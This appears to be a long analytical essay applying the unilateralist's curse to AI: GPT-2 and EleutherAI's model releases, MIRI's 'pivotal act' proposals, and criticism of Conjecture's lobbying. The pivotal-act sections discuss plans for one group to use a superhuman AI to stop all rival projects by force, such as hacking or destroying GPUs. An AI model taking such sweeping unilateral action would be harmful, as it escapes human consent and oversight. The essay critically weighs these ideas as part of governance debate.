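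OpenAI released its own full-sized model on 5 November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that larger models had appeared since August. Researchers at Cornell University, an OpenAI partner, had asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. The full-sized model scored 6.91 and the version already public scored 6.72, so releasing the full-sized model seemed to add little risk. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Leahy published his inferior copy on 13 November.

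It is hard to tell how much the nine-month delay achieved. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported finding people discussing misuse on public forums, but no code or working plans. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. They could also find out little about how far other groups had got with their replications, although the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide. They recommended that laboratories set up channels for discussing unreleased work, which is similar to the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose for the unilateralist's curse.

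### EleutherAI and GPT-NeoX-20B

Leahy co-founded EleutherAI in 2020. It began as an online group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private. The group considered AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important, and believed open models would help solve it.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that some safety research, especially interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings, requires direct access to the weights, and that some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 had already existed for some time without catastrophe, so EleutherAI reasoned that models of that size were evidently not "world-endingly dangerous" and that researchers could learn from them before more dangerous ones arrived. It also argued that more than 99% of the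 damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple the method was. Well-funded groups could then build their own models, and OpenAI had estimated its lead at about six months at best. However, EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, since nobody could know what such a system might do.

In February 2022 EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, described it as the largest public dense language model (one that uses all its parameters for every word), ahead of several with 13 billion. They conceded that the release might speed up work on AI capabilities, but expected the effect to be small because the most aggressive developers already had stronger models. They added that their argument depended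 on the circumstances of this release and that others should consider their own cases carefully. The acknowledgements thank several outside researchers for feedback on drafts, including John Schulman of OpenAI and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, though giving feedback doesn't mean that they approved of the release.

The warnings are less well documented. A 2023 critique of Conjecture reports that several people in AI safety, including Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, privately told Leahy and EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control. Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and said it contained inaccuracies. If the report is accurate, the warning was about the collective itself more than any particular model. The report does not show how many people objected or how much harm they expected, so it is not enough to determine whether EleutherAI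 would have failed the 80,000 Hours test for risky projects.

The promised research did happen. Black and colleagues listed seven studies that earlier public models had made possible, including work on how much models memorise of their training text. In one study, researchers located facts inside GPT-J, a smaller model from EleutherAI's circle, and edited them. Critics of Conjecture accept that EleutherAI's models enabled some valuable safety research by others. They rate EleutherAI's own safety research under Leahy much lower, and say that most of its publications advanced capabilities.

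### The link to Stability AI

Those critics' more serious complaint concerns Stability AI, which raised $100 million to train large models and released most of them openly. They say that its founder, Emad Mostaque, was active in EleutherAI's online chat and recruited much of his first team there. Stability credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. Stability also gave EleutherAI computing power and employed some of its key staff. In February 2023 Mostaque said that EleutherAI had essentially split in two, with one part working on capabilities at Stability and the other on alignment at Conjecture.

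If this account is right, the reported warning was partly correct. EleutherAI had reasonably concluded that the weights would not help its rivals much. But it also assembled a group of skilled people whom an ambitious company could hire, and it did not address that risk in its published reasons for release. The critics themselves say that Stability had made few algorithmic advances by 2023, and Mostaque could have recruited elsewhere, so it is uncertain how much EleutherAI contributed to race dynamics.

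Stable Diffusion also exposed a weakness in staged release. Stability planned to host the model itself before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Would someone else have released the models anyway?

Most conditions of the unilateralist's curse were present in 2019. Several groups could act, and none needed OpenAI's permission. OpenAI and Leahy both worried about misinformation but disagreed about whether release would make it worse. However, Leahy and the Brown students both relied on computers provided by Google, which Leahy said had asked for no formal qualifications or application. The number of people able to act therefore depended partly on Google, which could have asked what they intended to publish.

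The difficult condition is that the act must change the outcome. If Leahy's copy had worked, releasing it on 1 July would have made a full-sized model public at most two months before the Brown students released theirs. GPT-NeoX-20B was probably also only months ahead, since Meta and the BigScience research collaboration had both published larger models by July 2022.

But hindsight makes this defence look stronger than it was, and anyone can use it. Suppose six groups have the same model, and five of them each have an independent 30% chance of publishing it within a year. There is then an 83% chance that at least one of them will, so the sixth can say, fairly accurately, that its restraint would probably only delay the release. If all six reason this way, publication is certain. As Shlegeris argued to Leahy, restraint is worth more when others are also holding back.

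EleutherAI's version of the argument also did not show that people who could only download a model would soon have one. EleutherAI listed several companies and institutes that had trained very large models, which showed that well-funded groups could obtain the technology, but Black and colleagues observed that such groups usually did not release their models. EleutherAI answered that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of the damage and could not be stopped. It offered no data for those figures, though the case for release depends heavily on them.

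### Open weights in 2026

The specific fears about GPT-2 now look exaggerated, or at least premature. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that training a model of its class from scratch cost only about $20, though that figure applies to the smallest version. Clark, by then at Anthropic, reflected on OpenAI's decision and said that people can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. *GPT2 five years on* quotes his policy lesson, which was to advocate a few ideas that would be good in any future instead of relying on one confident prediction of risk.

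OpenAI published no more open language models until 2025, when its chief operating officer announced plans for the "first since GPT-2" (Willison, 2025). In the meantime, other developers had made open weights common. GPT-NeoX-20B needed one or two powerful graphics cards to run in 2022, while in November 2026 Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model on his laptop. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest closed ones.

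A developer that withholds a model today can therefore expect to gain a few months, as OpenAI did in 2019, and an understanding among a few Western laboratories would not extend that by much. Those months may still matter a lot if defenders use them to prepare. When EleutherAI released a model weaker than GPT-3, it could point to GPT-3's harmless record, but the first group to publish a model with a new and dangerous ability will have no such record to cite. Releasing a model probably also helps safety research less than it once did, because outside researchers, who had few large models to study in 2022, now have many.

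## Plans for one group to stop all other AI projects

A pivotal act, as most critics use the term, is a single large step by one group that ends the danger from all other AI projects. The group would build an AI much more capable than people, keep it under control, and use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. The idea comes from MIRI and became better known after the institute released a series of conversations in 2021. Nobody has carried out such an act, so critics are judging an intention, unlike in the cases of Leahy and EleutherAI, who published code and weights.

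The phrase "pivotal act" originally had a wider meaning. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, traces it to an article on the reference site Arbital. The article defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". One example is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, to give them time to work out how to make AI safe. A treaty might also qualify under this definition. According to the post, most people probably picked up the phrase from context without reading the article, so the two sides sometimes argue about different things.

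### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky explained why he thinks such an act necessary in *AGI Ruin*, an essay from June 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. His premise is that people cannot just decide not to build it, because the chips it needs (GPUs) are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back, weaker ones would still build it later, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

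Yudkowsky argues that building an AI system too weak to be dangerous would not help. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He also dismisses gentle uses of AI, such as having GPT-4 improve public debate on Twitter. He concludes that while only a few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for something large enough to stop the rest.

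The argument also assumes that persuasion and law will be too slow. In replies to Critch on LessWrong, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth both pointed to gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous to study them. Wentworth wrote that people know what plagues look like and that no giant economic incentive drives the research, yet the world had not banned it. He saw little reason to expect governments to do better with AI.

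Finally, these plans require one group's success to be enough to stop every other project. MIRI (2017) set out this reasoning in a fundraising appeal, working backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity would need a stable period to decide what it wants in the long run, and that somebody would first have to end the "acute risk period". MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was for a well-run project to build an AI with only the abilities it needed and use it to automate a few engineering tasks.

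Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" with tiny machines that seek them out. He says he does not advocate this and uses it as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. He also insists that no weak pivotal act exists, because an AI able to stop every other project would be dangerous if its builders had made a mistake, and if people could do the job without such an AI, they could do it now.

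The claim that one success is enough looks like the weakest premise. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI's strategy, points out in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that if someone burned all the GPUs, everyone would start building new ones the next day. A reader of Critch's first post commented that every government would then regard the group as an enemy, so its AI would have to be able to defeat their armed forces. Wentworth agreed that destroying the chips once would not be enough and suggested, only as an illustration, machines that are very hard to eradicate. A group that wanted to keep others from building AI would probably have to keep enforcing its decision for years, which is closer to governing than to a single act.

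### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch published two posts against the idea in 2022. In the first, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he considers an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. By force he means methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The institution might hack into competitors' computers, send small robots to destroy their hardware, flood the media with campaigns against them, or threaten to do such things unless they shut down.

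Critch expects the intention to stop all other AI projects to damage an institution long before it has an AGI. The institution would have to hire people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and these people would find it hard to collaborate with anyone in good faith. As the staff grew, colleagues who did not know one another well would start to suspect that newcomers with more conventional opinions might betray the plan. If the team obtained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves.

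Competitors would probably find out that the institution was willing to destroy their equipment, because employees change jobs. Critch thinks they would fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. They would also see the contest as winner-takes-all and take more risks to build AGI first, which would intensify the race dynamics that make AGI dangerous.

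Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world allows other projects to continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he calls it fallacious to conclude that the first group must therefore stop the others itself. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and can demonstrate them to neutral but influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. He even supports developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he does not want AGI developers to plan them.

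Critch did not think he was describing a majority view. He had heard the argument from dozens of people, and at least a dozen had made clear that they were serious. Others joked that a laboratory should "melt all the chip fabs", and he worried that outsiders could not tell the jokes from the serious proposals. He was relieved that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold the view.

His second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes an alternative. Critch distinguishes a pivotal outcome, meaning a world that has moved onto a safer path, from a single agent's act that brings it about. His example is a much more secure internet, with a network of pulse devices that shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each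 designed, built or installed part of it.

Critch quotes Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists and agrees with it, but draws the opposite conclusion. If anything strong enough to work is unsafe in one group's hands, no single group should try. Critch argues that a process can happen piece by piece and does not keep alarming everyone else. A company using one also need not employ people who think like "villains", a term he takes from Wentworth. A chief executive might reasonably wonder whether such employees would leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company for the greater good. Critch does not predict that a process will succeed, and he leaves open whether his own example would make the world safe.

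### The replies

Wentworth replied that Critch had listed problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of the alternative. Critch answered that people who analyse the act in isolation overlook the fear and panic leading up to it. Wentworth saw the argument but stood by his point, saying that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of completing a pivotal act by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for other people's reactions. He gave no calculation for this estimate, which depends on how likely governments are to act. About a year later he wrote that he should lose some credit as a forecaster, because the world had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities.

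A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected to the word "fallacy", saying that people who favour a pivotal act have usually considered whether institutions could be persuaded and are much more pessimistic about it. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. The objection seems right about the logic. Critch shows that the conclusion does not follow from the two premises he grants, but defenders also hold that governments will fail, which he disputes but does not disprove. Paul Christiano granted part of that premise in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He thought there was a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the risk, but he doubted that a pivotal act was the only way to prevent unsafe AI.

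Yudkowsky replied to the second post that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary.

The longest defence came from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He welcomed discussion of processes but objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to plan for it openly, because if one is needed, the alternative is to give up. He also distinguished the risk that a project causes harm from the risk that harm follows it, whatever the cause. American regulators who restricted COVID-19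 tests early in the pandemic prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, extra partners and procedures could slow the most careful AI project until a careless one overtook it.

Bensinger estimated that, if the future is saved, there is a 2–5% chance that a process will be what saves it. One of his opponents gave about the same odds for a planned pivotal act. The opponent thought the two sides disagreed partly because they differed on how likely disaster was, since people who are nearly certain of disaster have more reason to take risks. That would explain why neither side changed the other's mind.

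### Did MIRI intend to do it?

In its early years, MIRI intended to build a world-changing AI. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us." Dai had argued against this plan since 2004. In his 2025 post, he says that a small team could never have been confident enough that it had found every hidden flaw, so the plan was pointless if the team was too cautious to launch and reckless otherwise. He adds that most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted MIRI with such power. Steven Byrnes, who described his reply as about a quarter devil's advocacy, answered that the plan was bad but that its supporters thought every other plan was worse. He argued that a large international project would face most of the same problems.

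MIRI's later position is less clear. Some readers thought the 2017 appeal described MIRI's own plan. Bensinger corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, writing that the appeal described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. Jessica Taylor, who took part in discussions at MIRI, recalls colleagues considering acts such as melting all GPUs. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, they told her the act had to be much bigger. But she says it is unclear how much MIRI hoped to do itself, partly because so much of its work was confidential.

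Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, sees an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds AGI on how to use it well. He could not rule out that MIRI had also planned to build such a system, but he thought it unlikely and objected to critics who treat it as common knowledge. Another participant replied that using AI to stop all rivals would be a power grab by normal standards, whoever did it, because private citizens would have to start with terrorism and might end in insurrection.

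### Can a plan alone be unilateralist?

A pivotal act would be an extreme unilateralist action, since one group would settle the future of AI for everyone, probably irreversibly. The unilateralist's curse would fully apply. If ten projects each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is safe enough to use in this way, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 40%. Defenders can answer that the curse already applies to building AGI, because the most reckless developer decides for everyone, and that a pivotal act is meant to end that situation. This is a serious reply, but it helps only if the group that acts has judged its AI's safety correctly.

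In its 2017 appeal, MIRI asked for a project with strong security, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good, and said that no existing project met all these conditions. Bensinger later explained that "trustworthy command" meant, among other things, that managers would let technical leaders delete the code if necessary. These standards are demanding, but none requires the agreement of anyone outside the project.

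An intention to carry out a pivotal act doesn't affect others until someone acts on it or they learn of it or suspect it. Publishing an argument for pivotal acts is dissent, which other people remain free to reject. Recruiting staff for such a plan, or secretly building towards it, is conduct, and others may reasonably respond before the plan succeeds. Advising a frontier lab to carry one out falls in between, because the lab can refuse but its competitors may still hear of the advice. Critch's objection is strongest against an AGI developer that intends a pivotal act, though he said that the successful developers had no such intention. It applies less to a research institute that had no AGI and no prospect of one soon.

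There is little direct evidence that the idea damaged trust. Critch describes plausible reactions but names no company that changed its plans out of fear. One of his readers thought developers already had more than enough reasons to race. Another wrote that advocating pivotal acts makes decision-makers less willing to cooperate with the AI safety community, but gave no example. In 2017 MIRI described itself as generally on good terms with leading developers.

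Dai claims more specifically that MIRI's plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg reportedly encountered the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, who later introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes replied that this shows the effect of publicity, which MIRI could have sought without planning to build anything. He doubts that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, since they probably never expected it to succeed. The known facts fit Byrnes's account better than Dai's.

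The clearest drawback is confusion about what MIRI wanted. People who had followed the institute for years were still arguing about it in December 2025, and Dai wrote that Yudkowsky had a particular task in mind for the AI and kept it secret. Such secrecy may be sensible if disclosing the task would be dangerous, but it means outsiders cannot check the reassurances they are given.

### From pivotal acts to a treaty

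MIRI has since changed its approach. *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* describes how it scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it turned to policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It has promoted such an agreement with a book and a public campaign. MIRI's Malo Bourgon discussed the idea in May 2026 on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in the episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*

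AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* also argues for delay, and considers why people in AI safety had been reluctant to argue for it. One worry was that they would mainly slow the United States and discourage the most careful companies, so that less careful developers would build advanced AI first. A treaty binding every major power would avoid this problem, but it would need the coordination that Yudkowsky and Wentworth had thought unrealistic.

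Most of Critch's objections about intentions do not apply to the treaty. Its supporters can argue for it in public, no laboratory has to prepare an attack on its competitors, and it takes effect only if governments agree. It is close to what Critch called a pivotal process, though Habryka calls an international ban a pivotal act in the original sense.

The questions that Yudkowsky put to Critch now apply to MIRI's own proposal. *AGI Ruin* implies that a halt that missed some countries or covered only the largest developers would merely buy time. An effective halt would need intrusive monitoring of computing power and some way to deal with states that refused to join. Only the states that signed would have consented to this. Habryka mentions that a programme to increase human intelligence might follow the halt, so that more capable people could return to the problem. Those people would still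 have to decide who may build superintelligence and whose agreement they need.

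## Conjecture's dealings with governments and funders

In June 2023, two anonymous critics accused Conjecture of misleading investors and of trying to persuade governments of the danger of AI in a way that could make it harder for other groups to gain access to them. This is the most explicit accusation of unilateralism among the seven cases, because the critics used the word themselves and applied it to Conjecture and its chief executive.

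### The company

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in late 2021. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a loose collective, and their frustration with running it was one reason they started a company. Alfour had headed a firm of more than 30 people that worked on the Tezos cryptocurrency. The three planned to do research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They thought a for-profit company could raise money quickly and still be mostly free to expand the research.

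In 2022 Conjecture raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. The backers it named included Nat Friedman, former head of the software site GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried. It also sought money from funders connected with effective altruism, who gave much less than it asked for. Its staff grew from four to at least 22, but growth slowed in 2023, apparently because the company could not raise enough money to sustain it.

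Conjecture's early research was mostly on interpretability and on concepts for thinking about language models. Its best-known essay described a language model as a simulator that can play whatever characters fit its prompt. In November 2022 the company switched to "cognitive emulation", which aims to build AI of limited ability that reasons in steps resembling human thought. The two people behind the simulator essay left around then, and several interpretability researchers left after the switch. The company also sold a transcription tool, Verbalize.

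In July 2022 Conjecture published its infohazard policy, a set of rules for keeping potentially dangerous research secret. The policy separated projects, so employees might not know the details of their colleagues' work, or even that some projects existed. Leahy, as "appointed infohazard coordinator", had access to everything. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules. Many expressed support, it said, but none publicly committed to a policy of its own. The secrecy was a change for Leahy, who had argued a year earlier for publishing large models.

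Leahy also spent a lot of time talking to British policymakers, journalists and researchers at other AI companies. The accusation of unilateralism is mainly about this outreach.

### The accusations

The critics published their post on the EA Forum and LessWrong under the name Omega. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the community. They thought using their real names would harm them professionally, and warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain from the post. Before publishing, they sent drafts to Conjecture and a few experienced alignment researchers.

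Much of the post criticises Conjecture's rapid hiring and its research, which Omega thought would not meet the standard of a workshop paper even if combined. Omega also alleged that Leahy and his company misrepresented themselves to investors and officials, that their outreach was alarmist and might reduce opportunities for others, that they reacted badly to criticism, and that the company lacked adequate governance to restrain its founders.

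Omega wrote that Conjecture's actions "may be unilateralist and prevent important relationships from being formed by other actors". Their recommendations drop the "may", referring to "these unilateral actions" and citing Leahy's past unilateralist actions as another reason for concern. Their summary advises Conjecture to "avoid unilateral engagement with important stakeholders". Taken literally, this is an extraordinary restriction, since it would stop a company from speaking to an official or an investor without other people's agreement. The fuller advice is more reasonable. It asks Conjecture to take care in such meetings and to describe its place in the field accurately.

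Omega also recommended that effective altruist funders give Conjecture no more money until it had produced some high-quality research and had a stronger governance structure, such as an independent board that would take control in certain circumstances. They suggested that most people could find better jobs elsewhere. They asked the community to consider how far to legitimise Conjecture by inviting it to career fairs, hosting its events, or using it as the legal and financial host for two training programmes, MATS and ARENA. They said they did not want people to shun the company or stop reading its research.

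### What the evidence consisted of

Omega's evidence varied a good deal from one charge to another.

| Charge | Public record | Confidential reports | Omega's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading investors | None cited | One researcher's recollection; unnamed people who had spoken to investors or to Conjecture's leaders | Leahy tells people the story they will find most compelling |
| Misleading officials | None cited | Unnamed sources | Conjecture's weak research means that its staff lack expert standing |
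| Alarmist outreach | Interviews in which Leahy called AGI "god-like" | Reports that policymakers' goodwill was falling | Such language may make existential risk less credible |
| Rejecting feedback | Unanswered questions under posts about cognitive emulation | Several people who had tried to give feedback | The company's answers missed the point |
| Weak governance | The infohazard policy | None cited | Founders may give way to commercial pressure |

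Omega later said that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions, formed partly in conversations. Even if that is true of the post as a whole, the claim about damaged relations with governments depends almost entirely on confidential sources. Omega gave no names or dates and described no meeting. They acknowledged that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond, and later added a suggestion that readers talk to others in the field and draw their own conclusions.

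Confidential testimony still has some value. People who deal with officials have good reasons to stay anonymous, and criticising someone publicly can hurt the critic in a small field with few funders. But readers cannot tell whether the reports of lost goodwill came from several officials or from one competitor who had heard a story second-hand. They also cannot tell whether an official disliked Leahy's manner, disliked his proposals, or did not believe that AI could cause human extinction. Only a complaint about his manner would support the charge that Conjecture was making things harder for groups with the same aim.

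### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's executives responded to the draft with a statement, which Omega published in full. They called the post "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and refused to answer it line by line. They said it contained inaccuracies, criticised strategies the company had abandoned, and obscured the details of private conversations so that nobody could rebut them. They also objected that the draft included nothing positive about Leahy and presented mistakes he had publicly admitted as signs of low integrity.

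The executives also accused Omega of using confidential material. In August 2022, Conjecture had discussed its plans in a private online channel with staff of the FTX Future Fund and about 15 of its regrantors, people authorised by the fund to recommend grants. According to Conjecture, most of the post's content came from that channel, so either somebody had leaked it or one of the post's authors had belonged to the channel. The executives offered to publish the whole discussion if the other participants agreed. They thought Conjecture's reputation for secrecy was unfair, since it had been scrutinised more closely in these conversations than almost any other organisation in the field.

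The executives also disputed the charge of unilateralism. They said that strategic disagreements with AI safety circles in the San Francisco Bay Area were "bleeding into reputational accusations". Conjecture had criticised effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. It thought that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, and that tests by the Alignment Research Center had helped make the model look safer than it was. In the executives' view, Omega assumed that the Bay Area consensus was correct and then described Conjecture's alternative as "risking unilateral action". They thought this consensus had contributed to the push for superintelligence.

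The executives thought Omega was also blaming the wrong people for race dynamics. They argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they had always wanted to, not because the market demanded it. They quoted an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In their view, anyone who wanted to slow the race should therefore push for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it.

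To continue the discussion, Conjecture asked Omega to rewrite the post as a set of questions, or at least to make it more balanced. It also offered to help create a questionnaire on which every AI organisation would state its plans, and repeated a standing offer to debate anyone in public. It said it had sometimes declined private debates because the other person did not want to be on the record, which might explain part of its reputation for avoiding criticism.

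### Omega's answer and edits

Omega did not rewrite the post, but they made its tone more neutral, particularly in the passages about Leahy, and made it clearer that he had admitted the errors in his copy of GPT-2. They denied that most of the post came from the private channel, but removed some figures on Conjecture's growth plans and a reference to one conversation about its early research priorities, in case these were what Conjecture meant. They said the allegations of misrepresentation had come from elsewhere.

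Omega made further edits by 16 June, after readers had commented. They softened "We would advise against working at Conjecture" to say that most other AI safety organisations were better places to work, and noted who might still fit in well. They also added a section on the research team's limited experience and an example of the governance structure they had in mind. They kept the passages on unilateral action.

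Omega also denied that Conjecture's opinions about other organisations had influenced them. They considered its view of the Alignment Research Center reasonable, called OpenAI "extremely harmful for the world", and were uncertain about Anthropic. They thought Conjecture had contributed far less to race dynamics than OpenAI or Anthropic had, but said that those companies' faults did not excuse Conjecture's.

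These statements weaken Conjecture's claim that the accusation was a defence of the frontier labs. Omega did not regard criticism of OpenAI as unilateralist, and someone who agreed with all of Conjecture's policies could still object if it exaggerated its standing to a minister. But the two did disagree about strategy. Omega recommended jobs on the alignment teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic over jobs at Conjecture, while Conjecture thought that people who cared about the race should oppose all three companies. People are more likely to see a meeting with a minister as a threat to others' work if they think that work is going in the right direction.

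### What investors knew

The charge about investors is the most specific, but Omega narrowed it considerably in the comments. According to the post, an experienced safety researcher remembered Leahy saying that Conjecture was mainly concerned with AI safety but that he would tell investors it was very interested in making products. Omega later added that several sources had said Conjecture focused much more on products when pitching to investors than when pitching to effective altruists. But they said they were not accusing Leahy of hiding his interest in alignment, which would have been nearly impossible given how often he discussed it in public. They meant only that investors got the impression that products came first.

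A commenter who asked current and former employees heard a different account, in which Leahy had been very direct about wanting to reduce existential risk and every investor had known what they were paying for. Plural, the firm through which Ian Hogarth invested, publicly describes Conjecture as a start-up "dedicated to applied and scalable AI Alignment research", which fits this account. But a public profile does not show what Leahy said in private meetings, and other investors may have heard something else.

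Omega itself estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products, so the interest in products was genuine. Companies often stress different parts of their plans to different audiences, which is deceptive only when it misleads someone about something that matters to their decision. The evidence does not establish that this happened. Even if it did, the charge would be dishonesty, and the main victims would be the investors. Other safety start-ups would suffer only if those investors then refused to fund them.

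### Standing as experts

Omega had heard that Conjecture presented itself to governments as a group of experts with stature in the AI safety community, "when in reality they are not". When a reader asked what this meant, Omega said they did not put Conjecture on the same level as the leading researchers at organisations like Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, or on the alignment teams of the large AI companies. Their main reason was the quality of Conjecture's research.

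A researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected this standard and said that an expert who advises governments should have thought deeply about the problem, understand AI in general and know the range of opinion in the field. The researcher thought Leahy did fairly well on these measures, judging mostly by his talks and podcasts, and estimated that closer to 10 than to 100 people were clearly more expert. The researcher also objected to ranking people by employer, because some CHAI staff hardly worked on safety.

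This reply is persuasive about expertise, because governments often take advice from people who explain a subject well and have published little original research on it. But a claim to stature in a community is different, because an official might reasonably infer from it that other researchers broadly share the speaker's views. The CHAI researcher said it would be bad if Conjecture presented controversial opinions as common ground, but did not think Omega was alleging this. If Leahy had presented his opinions that way, he would have resembled the invented campaign director who claimed to speak for the whole field. Omega's post does not show that he did, because it does not report what he told officials.

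### Alarm and goodwill

The complaint about alarmism rests partly on interviews with CNN and Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, in which Leahy called AGI "god-like". Omega doubted that this description was helpful, but welcomed the greater public awareness of AI risk and credited Leahy with being a vocal advocate for safety. One LessWrong reader thought that Leahy had improved most of the news articles in which he appeared. The reader asked Omega to name specific things Leahy had done wrong instead of making vague criticisms, and asked why they called him a unilateralist.

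Omega answered that this kind of relationship-building is "unilateralist when it can decrease goodwill amongst policymakers". This definition is too broad to be useful. Almost any meeting with an official could go badly, so the definition would cover even one that every other organisation in the field had approved. Omega does not say in the post whether anybody had asked Conjecture to postpone a meeting, or whether the company knew that another group was already talking to the same office.

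Under the 80,000 Hours test, Conjecture should have stopped if a significant minority of informed colleagues expected significant harm. No public evidence shows how many did before June 2023. After that, the company knew that some people in its field thought its outreach was harmful, and it had more reason to ask them for details. But two anonymous authors and an unknown number of sources are too little evidence to tell how large the minority was. Omega also cited no studies on whether blunt warnings make officials less receptive, which is a question about public campaigning in general.

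### Feedback and control

Omega reported that several people had found it very hard to give Conjecture private feedback. Its leaders would raise many counterarguments that missed the main point, and some employees would suggest that the critic had ulterior motives. Conjecture's reply to a draft of the post fits this description fairly well, since it attacked the post's tone and Omega's motives and left most of the individual points unanswered.

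But Conjecture had also published a retrospective that admitted weaknesses in its research, and had changed its research programme. It had run public debates, and Omega praised one between Alfour and Paul Christiano. Conjecture offered Omega a debate, but Omega declined because they did not have the capacity. A public debate would also have been difficult for people who wanted to stay anonymous. Conjecture seems to have preferred open argument to private criticism, which is a weakness because others may need to warn it privately about a meeting with a minister.

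Omega's criticism of the company's governance is better supported. As far as Omega knew, the founders controlled most of the votes and venture capital firms owned about a third of the shares. The infohazard policy concentrated power further, because only Leahy could see all of the company's work. Omega pointed out that employees can restrain technology companies by protesting or leaving. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI contract, after its staff objected, and several safety researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Employees cannot do this if they do not know what their company is doing.

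A reader argued that merely having an infohazard policy put Conjecture far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Omega replied that the policy had no legal force, since Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it. They preferred what they called "springing governance", in which an independent board would take over the voting rights, but not the founders' financial stake, if the company passed a certain valuation or AGI seemed close. Omega also worried that Conjecture would fail to make money from products and turn to training larger language models. Such a board might have prevented that shift, but it would not have affected the outreach, because it would have had no power while Conjecture was still a small company arranging meetings with officials.

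### Does the unilateralist's curse apply to lobbying?

Lobbying matches the theory in some ways. Any organisation can ask an official for a meeting without the others' permission, and people who share an aim may disagree about whether a blunt warning will help.

But a briefing rarely produces the whole effect by itself, as the first group to act does in the model of the unilateralist's curse. An official who hears Leahy argue for a ban can consult other advisers, ignore him or ask for a second meeting. Armstrong had this kind of protection in mind when he argued that institutions can tolerate many individual mistakes. Other safety groups can also tell the official that they disagree, if they know what Leahy said.

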